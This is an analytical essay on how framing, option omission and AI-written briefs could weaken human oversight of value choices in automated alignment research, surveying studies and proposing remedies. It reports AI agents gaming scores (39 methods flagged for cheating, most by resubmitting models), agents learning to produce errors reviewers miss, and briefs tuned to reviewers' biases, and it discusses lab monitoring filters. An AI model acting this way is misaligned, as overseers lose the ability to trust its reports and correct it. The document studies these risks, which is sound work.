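where p is the probability of the option it chose. A confidence of 90% therefore means p = 0.95, and a confidence of 20% means p = 0.60. The sure programme won both times because 0.60 is still more than half. In a rewritten version of the problem the effect went the other way, and the loss wording lowered the probability of the gamble by about 11 points. A developer therefore can't correct for the frame by subtracting a fixed amount.

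If a brief contained only Jev's recommendation, the decider would see the same advice under either wording of the question. If the brief also gave Jev's confidence, she would see 90% or 20% depending on the wording, and so might treat A as an obvious choice or a close call.

A model's success on famous problems is also poor evidence that it will do well on others. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a well-known probability problem, which it answered correctly all 500 times, and an adapted version, which it got wrong all 500 times. List order also mattered in one choice between two safety programmes. Jev picked the programme that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when it was listed second and in 65.6% when it was listed first.

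Models are at least easier to test than people. A developer can test each wording hundreds of times, using a fresh copy of the AI system each time, and measure the first-frame gap directly. If the system rates A at 8 out of 10 when the request mentions honesty and at 6 when it mentions deception, the brief should give both ratings. A system that passes this test could still write a brief that sways its reader, and testing for that requires human readers.

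### Who shapes the options before the choice?

All these experiments start with the options already in place. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that much of the important influence comes earlier. Ji takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big, usually irreversible decisions that a person makes knowingly, aware of the life she is giving up. Someone who drifts ends up in a new situation through inertia or circumstance.

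Ji argues that AI systems rank possible paths, choose the format of the options and describe some futures as realistic, and that people come to see those futures as the ones available to them. People then choose among them without pressure, so the choice looks like opting even though they have partly drifted into it. One example is a student who takes up computer science because AI has made it look valuable, while AI is also automating the entry-level jobs she hopes to get.

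According to Ji, this can happen however many options a person has. That possibility challenges the remedy of rival option sets, because several models with the same assumptions about what is realistic could all leave out the same options, even if their combined list is long. Ji supports this view with cases and philosophical argument, not measurements. The view also needs a comparison with parents, teachers and career advisers, who influence which futures look realistic too. AI systems add to the problem only if they narrow the range more than those people do, or do it less visibly. The argument fits a choice of career better than a choice between training methods, because a developer can often retrain a model that turns out badly.

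Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) make a related argument in *The social consequences of AI delegation* and accept that it depends on such comparisons. They define delegation as adopting an AI system's recommendation, interpretation or framing in an important decision with little checking, comparison or thought. They warn that when people work fast or handle many cases, human approval can become a rubber stamp because the machine supplies the framing, alternatives and default. They have no new data, and they say existing studies can't show how common delegation is because most record what people intend to do or say they do. They also point out that AI advice can show people alternatives they would never have considered.

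In their view, oversight is real only if the human has the time, information, incentives and attention to contest the system's output. A decider with plenty of time and full attention still could not contest the omission of D from the invented brief.

Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, turn part of this concern into mathematics. In their model, a decider gives an AI system a menu S. The system interprets it as another set, I(S), and recommends whichever item in I(S) ranks highest in its own preferences. It may therefore overlook options or recommend something that isn't on the menu. The only restriction is that adding options to a menu never removes anything from its interpretation:

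if S ⊆ T, then I(S) ⊆ I(T)

There is a proof that an AI system's recommendations alone often don't reveal its preferences. Its advice can match the decider's preferences every time even though the system ranks the options differently.

Suppose a system misreads "delay release by three months" as a version of training B. The system and the decider both prefer A to B, and the decider also prefers B to D.

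| Menu | How the system reads it | Recommendation | Decider's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | A | A |
| A, D | A, B | A | A |
| B, D | B | B | B |
| A, B, D | A, B | A | A |

The record is perfect, yet the system has never considered D. Its ranking might put D first or last, and nobody could tell which from its advice. The person deciding would probably conclude that the system had weighed the delay and rejected it. If a delay later became easy to accept and she preferred D, the system would keep recommending A.

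Offering one option at a time exposes the mistake, because the system answers "B" both when the menu contains only B and when it contains only D. Kops and Tsakas prove that an observer can recover the system's ranking and its interpretation of every menu if its recommendations meet three conditions:

1. Different single options always produce different answers.
2. Choices between pairs never run in a circle.
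3. If an option wins in a small menu and in a larger one that contains it, it also wins in every menu in between.

These theorems describe an idealised adviser with one fixed ranking, and the paper has no experiment. Real systems may not fit the model, since Jev's choice between the two safety programmes depended on their order, and a menu in the theory has no order. In the model, the decider also supplies the menu, but in a prepared decision the system writes it. The one-at-a-time check can therefore reveal that a system has misread an option somebody asked about, but it can't find an option that nobody mentioned.

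### Which remedies have researchers tested with AI-written material?

The experiments with AI systems described here involve methods similar to some of the four remedies, but none tests a remedy on people choosing from a brief that a model wrote.

| Remedy | Closest evidence involving AI systems | Still untested in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Several frames | Lim and colleagues: models reworded questions and revised their own answers | Whether frames written by a model make people's choices less dependent on wording |
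| Consider the opposite | Park and colleagues: people often picked an adviser that argued for the opposite decision | Whether such arguments, or a prompt to look for them, offset the influence of an AI-written brief |
| Pre-committed criteria | None | Whether weights written in advance hold up against an AI-written brief |
| Rival option sets | Comparisons of models' errors and ideas, and AI debates with human judges | Whether people choose better from several models' lists than from one |

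Only putting the customer reviews before an AI summary weakened the summary's influence on human readers, and that is not one of the four remedies. The researchers had edited those summaries by hand, and people wrote the frames used in the chatbot experiments, so neither study measured how strongly a model's own unedited wording sways decisions.

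## Which remedies could keep humans in charge of value choices in automated alignment research?

The people in those experiments read short texts on familiar subjects. People overseeing automated alignment research would have a harder task, because AI systems would write the briefs, and eventually the standards too, on subjects that few people understand. How much a remedy can help depends on which parts of the work humans still do.

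### Two stages of automation

Bowkis and colleagues sketch an early stage and a later one. In the early stage, humans set targets and general directions, and agents train models to do better on alignment metrics, build test environments and watch other models for bad behaviour. Humans judge how far the results would carry over to real use, then write an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to scheme (pursue a hidden goal). In the later stage, agents invent metrics and whole lines of research, and they increasingly draft the assessment. Humans evaluate the results and decide which directions get resources.

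A funding body picks from applications that it didn't write, so the later stage consists almost entirely of prepared decisions. The early stage can have a framing problem even where no AI system writes the brief. Bowkis and colleagues note that staff surveys can feed into a safety assessment. Anthropic used one in its risk report of February 2026. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, the granularity of its questions and its framing.

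Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents could mislead humans even without deliberate sabotage. Much alignment research has no clear standard of success, and human judges make systematic errors when evaluating it. An agent trained on human approval learns to produce work that reviewers approve, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss.

Suppose that 70 of an agent's first 100 papers are sound, 20 have errors that reviewers catch, and 10 have errors that they miss. Reviewers approve 80. If training teaches the agent to write only papers like those 80, the visible errors disappear and the share with hidden errors rises from 10% to 12.5%. The reviewers now find nothing wrong, so they trust the agent more. In many fields later results would expose the hidden errors. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this would happen in time in alignment research, because an optimistic assessment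 could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before the errors are found.

The same pressure could act on framing. If reviewers approve a method more readily when its summary opens with "cuts deception by four-fifths" than with "triples needless refusals", an agent that learns from their approval will learn to open with the deception figure, without intending to mislead anyone. Bowkis and colleagues discuss errors, not wording, so this is an extrapolation. If it holds, an AI-written brief would be tuned to a particular reader's biases, which an ordinary language model's brief is not.

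### What humans still decide

The study of automated researchers by Chen and colleagues illustrates the early stage well. Humans chose the ten failures and the benchmarks for each. The failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of the goal) and concealing uncertainty. The agents, which each cost about $4 an hour, then produced 1,601 methods. The human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour.

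Chen and colleagues also tested whether humans should supply the starting idea. Thirty runs that began with an experienced researcher's idea reached scores similar to those of 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving each of five agents working in parallel a different human idea did not help either. Every run began with a survey of the published literature, so all the agents had access to human ideas, and the comparison concerns only who picks the direction. Because humans had defined the score the agents were working towards, the result supports letting agents search for methods but gives no support for letting them choose the score.

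The laboratories describe a similar division of labour. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claims to have an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, but says that people "still set our research priorities", judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a very small part of what its agents wrote, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that humans have the advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to abandon an approach. It describes a safety project in which agents designed every experiment, while humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

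These accounts come from the companies themselves, and they describe who makes a decision but not who prepares it. A researcher who decides which results to pursue is choosing among results that an agent selected and wrote up. Many other choices never reach her. In an analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. If research agents work the same way, the agent will usually make any value choice that arises during execution.

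### Where the value choices are

Programmes like these all involve four kinds of value choice, and a reviewer could easily overlook any of them when it appears in technical form.

| Value choice | Technical form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which behaviours count as failures | The list of benchmarks and the definition behind each | Whether needless refusal is on the list |
| What trade-off to accept | The formula that combines the scores | Five more refusals per hundred conversations for three fewer deceptive answers |
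| How much risk is tolerable | The threshold for release and the evidence for meeting it | How small a chance of scheming is small enough |
| Which directions get resources | Budgets, and rules for dropping a line of research | The share of computing power that goes to safety work |

The definitions already contain judgements. Chen and colleagues define a privacy violation as revealing or acting on personal information "where it should not", and power seeking as covert or harmful action for a "gratuitous" advantage. Whoever writes the benchmark has to decide when a model should not reveal or act on personal information and which advantages are gratuitous.

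The scoring formula contains more value choices. For each benchmark, the study measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. Suppose method X closes half of the gap on each of two benchmarks, while method Y closes 90% on one and 20% on the other. Y scores higher with an ordinary average (55% to 50%), but X scores higher with the geometric mean (50% to about 42%). Neither formula is more correct, because the choice depends on how much one dislikes uneven progress. Measuring the share of the gap is also a value choice. Raising one benchmark from 98% to 99% closes half of the gap, as does raising another from 40% to 70%, although the second improvement prevents 30 times as many failures on its test.

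The number of questions on a test can determine how much ability a developer will give up for safety, even if no one thinks of it that way. The study disqualified a method if, on any test of general ability, the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. At around 60% accuracy, the two intervals separate after a drop of about 9 percentage points on a test with 500 questions, but after a drop of about 3 points on a test with 5,000.

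In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests. The main experiments lacked this rule, which Training A would break. On the study's web page, they write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the paper, they use the more careful phrase "pre-specified benchmarks". A benchmark applies the same standard every time, but fallible humans still set that standard.

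In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) therefore separates designing metrics from running experiments. He groups metric design with conceptual research, the work of understanding what alignment should aim for, which he thinks is harder to automate because nothing verifies progress. He expects experiments to be automated first, which makes it more valuable to specify their target metrics well.

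If agents choose the metrics, they may choose the usual ones. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, gave a Claude agent the main ideas of 152 conference papers and compared its experiment plans with those in the papers. On a scale where 1 is a complete match, the plans averaged 0.36 and their evaluation protocols averaged 0.33. The agent often fell back on common models and standard metrics. A plan that differs from the paper's isn't necessarily worse, and the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model well behind today's best, because its training ended before the papers appeared. But a standard metric reflects the priorities of the people who made it standard, and an agent that picks one by habit will adopt those priorities without saying so. Bowkis and colleagues add that a flaw in an agent's metric would spread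 to all the later research that optimises against it.

### Matching the remedies to the decisions

The table applies the three tests of a remedy to alignment decisions, using evidence from the earlier experiments. The times are rough guesses.

| Remedy | Where it could act | Less influence from the frame? | Closer to stated values? | Missing options found? | Decider's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
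| Several frames | Results tables and safety assessments | Sometimes, though the first frame can persist | Unknown | No | Minutes per brief |
| Consider the opposite | Just before approval | Mixed results | Unknown; it could push her away from them | Rarely | Minutes per decision |
| Pre-committed criteria | When humans set targets and thresholds | Plausible, but untested for wording | The most promising of the four | Only if the criteria mention something the list lacks | An hour or more once, then little |
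| Rival option sets | When agents propose metrics, methods or directions | Not its purpose | Unknown | Often, unless the models share a blind spot | Grows with the length of the list |

Pre-committed criteria act earliest, at a point where the laboratories say humans are still in charge. They are also the only remedy that doesn't take much more effort as the number of decisions grows, because one set of weights can score a thousand methods. In the study of automated researchers, each agent has to write a short paper describing its method before training a model, and the system freezes the text so that nobody can rewrite the rationale once the score is known. A developer could freeze the humans' weights in the same way.

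Reusing the weights has a drawback, however, because once agents know the formula they will optimise for it, including whatever it measures badly. The best of about 150 scores is also likely to be too high by chance. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 2.6 times the standard deviation of the scoring noise. Of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating, 26 involved resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

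Rival option sets fit the stage where agents make proposals, but the study suggests that several copies of one model would be poor at producing them. For each alignment failure, the agents converged on a single approach. 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The agents could read one another's results, which must have encouraged this. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model judged novel, the winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In wider audits, the one for power seeking did much better and the one for sycophancy did worse. Mixed results are acceptable to someone who wants options to choose from, because she can reject the bad ones.

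The other two remedies apply late, to whatever the agents report. Each use takes little time, but someone has to repeat it for every brief, so the time adds up.

### The invented example from start to finish

The remedies need to be combined in order, and the decider in the invented example starts before any model has proposed anything. She writes that two needless refusals are as bad as one deceptive answer, then answers the reverse question and gets the same weight, 0.5. She also writes that each month of delay is as bad as 0.2 deceptive answers per hundred conversations, and that she expects to accept some extra refusals for more honesty. A colleague keeps the page. The case for setting weights this early rests on the child-care experiment, which concerned standards of evidence, so applying it to moral weights is an extrapolation. Writing the numbers down has firmer support, because people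 recall their earlier judgements badly.

Next, three models from different companies propose options without seeing one another's lists. Two requests mention a fixed release date, and the third says the date can move. Only the third model proposes D, the three-month delay. A colleague adds her ideas before reading the lists, because models tend to miss the same things. In the study by Si and colleagues, the agent saw the papers that had inspired a piece of research and had to come up with the idea for that research. Its best attempt fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the problem, but only 12% of those about the method. There is good evidence that models' errors and ideas overlap, but how often they omit the same good option is a guess, and so is the assumption that one of them will think of D.

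Someone then retests the trained models on fresh conversations, so that no method benefits from a lucky score. At the decider's weight, A and B differ by half a point. By the sample-size formula used earlier, telling them apart reliably takes about 29,000 conversations per method. Software can run that many, but a model would have to grade them. D's figures remain a forecast until someone trains it.

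The decider now sees every option in a table with a fixed format. The table lists the options in random order, gives counts per 1,000 conversations, and shows the result of her own formula in the last column. Below the table, each option is described as both "98% honest" and "2% deceptive", or the equivalent. The two phrases appear in a random order that is the same for every option.

| Option | Deceptive answers | Needless refusals | Delay | Her score (lower is better) |
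|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training B | 50 | 40 | none | 7.0 |
| Training D | 40 | 30 | three months | 6.1 |
| Training C | 30 | 100 | none | 8.0 |
| Training A | 20 | 90 | none | 6.5 |

Research on medical risks supports using numbers instead of words, but it measured how well people understood the risks, not what they chose. The phrases probably matter less at this point than in an ordinary brief, because the scores depend only on the figures, though no experiment has tested this.

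D leads, so she has to argue against it. She gives two reasons: D might take longer than three months, and users would keep the current model, which scores 11.5 with her weights, while they waited. If the developer expects to replace the new model within a year of today, D gives users three months at 11.5 and nine at 5.5. That averages 7.0, which is worse than A's 6.5 for the whole year. Each month of delay therefore adds 0.5 to D's average, not the 0.2 she wrote down. Support for arguing against the leading option comes mainly from studies of anchoring, and the results on framing are mixed. It helped here because she noticed a fact that her criteria had left out, but a different decider might have listed two objections and missed it.

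She records the change from 0.2 to 0.5 and her reason for it. The reason would apply to any option with a delay, so it passes the label-swapping check, but a colleague should review the change because it moved A into the lead. She then has to argue against A so that it gets the same scrutiny as D. Her objection is A's 90 refusals per thousand, which leads her to reconsider the weight she gave refusals. With the delay at 0.5 a month, B is never best, although it looks like a compromise. A is best for anyone whose weight on refusals is below about 0.58, and D is best for anyone above it.

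Her weight is 0.5, so she chooses A. The first brief, with its "98% honest", might have led her to A in ten minutes. With other weights, the method can change the choice. A decider with a weight of 0.7 would have picked B from the original list and now picks D. If the first decider could only place her weight between 0.4 and 0.7, the sequence would end without a winner, and she, or the people she answers to, would have to decide how bad a needless refusal is. That is the right outcome, because more figures from the models could not settle that question for her.

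It is unknown whether the sequence works as a whole. Its parts could interfere with one another. It also takes a lot of effort, and the chatbot experiments weakly suggested that mental effort might strengthen framing effects.

### Too many decisions

If the sequence took the decider two hours, applying it to all 1,601 methods in the study would take about 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Applying it once to the score for each of the ten failures would take 20 hours. The sequence therefore suits the few decisions that determine many others, such as the choice of a metric, a release threshold or a budget. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a paper on an automated research system, similarly argues that human expertise is most valuable at a few important points, because full automation lowers quality where a project needs expert judgement, and checking every step cancels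 out the time saved.

Without such a limit, human review may not keep up with the volume of work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. By Amdahl's law, if review takes 10% of a project's time and everything else becomes instant, the project runs at most ten times faster. A procedure that doubles review time cuts the maximum speedup to five times, so managers will always have a reason to drop it, or to keep it in name and let people sign without reading. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's warning about rubber stamps applies especially when laboratories compete on speed.

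Someone also has to decide which decisions are important enough, and if an agent does the sorting, that is itself a prepared decision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well the company oversees its agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a monitoring system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a human. That filter may work well for finding dangerous behaviour, which is its purpose. A similar filter for value choices would leave a model to decide what counts as one, and any choice it classed as technical would disappear from human view, just as D disappeared from the brief.

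A fixed rule could limit this by sending any change to a metric, threshold or budget to a human, whatever an agent thought of its importance. Humans would also read a random sample of the decisions left to agents. If 2% of those contain a value choice, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 about a 95% chance. A developer who found one would learn that the sorting misses some value choices, but not where the others are. Nobody has tested whether reviewers would recognise a hidden value choice, and the examples above suggest that many would miss one in the use of a confidence interval or a geometric mean.

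### Depending on AI systems to understand the options

All four remedies rely on the figures in the brief. If "2% deceptive" is wrong, every frame will repeat the error, and the decider will apply her weights to a wrong figure. Bowkis and colleagues' argument implies that the errors that survive review are the ones she is least able to see. They also expect some alignment work to eventually rest on arguments that no human can follow.

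Rival models help a little, because one can dispute another's estimate, as in the AI debates. But the judges in those experiments could follow the arguments, and two models with the same blind spot would miss the same errors. The decider could also read some raw test conversations before reading the brief, as the experiment with customer reviews suggests. This works for a needless refusal, which anyone can recognise, but it would not work for evidence about a model's internal workings.

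Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that humans would have less to read. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and its success would show how much the condensed version had kept. But this test rewards keeping whatever predicts the conclusions, which may not be what a person with particular values would want to know. Bowkis and colleagues point out a similar problem with having an agent select the key papers, since humans would have to trust its judgement of which ones matter.

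Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe a subtler form of dependence. A language model's answers reflect values from its training and its developers' decisions, and someone who treats those answers as neutral information may adopt the values without noticing. This could happen at the first step of the sequence if the decider asks a model how serious a needless refusal is before she writes down her weight, so she should ask only afterwards. Even then, years of working with the same models may already have shaped what she writes, and no procedure at the moment of decision can undo that.

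Humans can therefore keep setting weights for as long as they understand the consequences of the options, such as users receiving false answers or no answer. They will lose the ability to check whether the figures describe those consequences correctly sooner than that. To keep it, a developer needs better ways to check AI research, which none of the four remedies provides.

### Facts and values that come together

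The procedure assumes that humans can supply the values and models can supply the facts. In the example, the decider's 0.2 for a month of waiting looked like a value, but it also contained a forecast of how long the new model would stay in use. She can separate the two, leaving the models to make and dispute the forecast while she sets only the weights. This works when somebody notices that the number contains both.

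Technical and value judgments are harder to separate in definitions. Chen and colleagues count a model as deceptive when, under pressure, it states something it knows to be false, and they treat confident answers that hide uncertainty as a separate failure. Suppose 6% of A's answers are such confident guesses, and the other options produce none. If the definition of deception included these guesses, A's rate would rise from 2% to 8% and its score from 6.5 to 12.5, worse than every other option, with her weights unchanged. Whoever separated the two failures has therefore made the choice for her, and doing so took both technical knowledge and a view of what users are owed.

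The overlap will make it tempting to hand over more. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of its best model of April 2026 64% of the time. The researchers had erred at all of these moments, so this doesn't mean that models have better judgement overall. Anthropic also scored the suggestions against a goal that the researcher had already set. Being better at reaching a goal doesn't give a model a better claim to choose it. But in practice choosing goals and reaching them are mixed together, and a developer who sees models do better at the measurable part may stop asking about the rest.

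A workable compromise is to let humans and models revise the definitions together before any scores exist, then freeze them along with the weights. Reopening a definition would require a written reason, as changing a weight does. As with the weights, freezing causes problems if the first definition was poor, and worse ones if a new kind of failure appears that nobody had thought to define.

### Tests on alignment decisions

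None of the experiments described here compared people's alignment decisions with and without any of the four remedies. The study of automated researchers compared agents' ideas with humans' ideas and didn't examine how anyone chose among the results.

The nearest proposals come from Bowkis and colleagues. They suggest having non-experts work with agents on research problems that others solved after the models' training cutoff, while the researchers vary how the team reviews its work. They also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to find. Both designs could include a brief worded in two ways or a list with an option missing, and both have the advantage of a known answer. The choice between A and D has no known answer, so an experiment on it would also need to ask people about their values separately, before they saw any brief.
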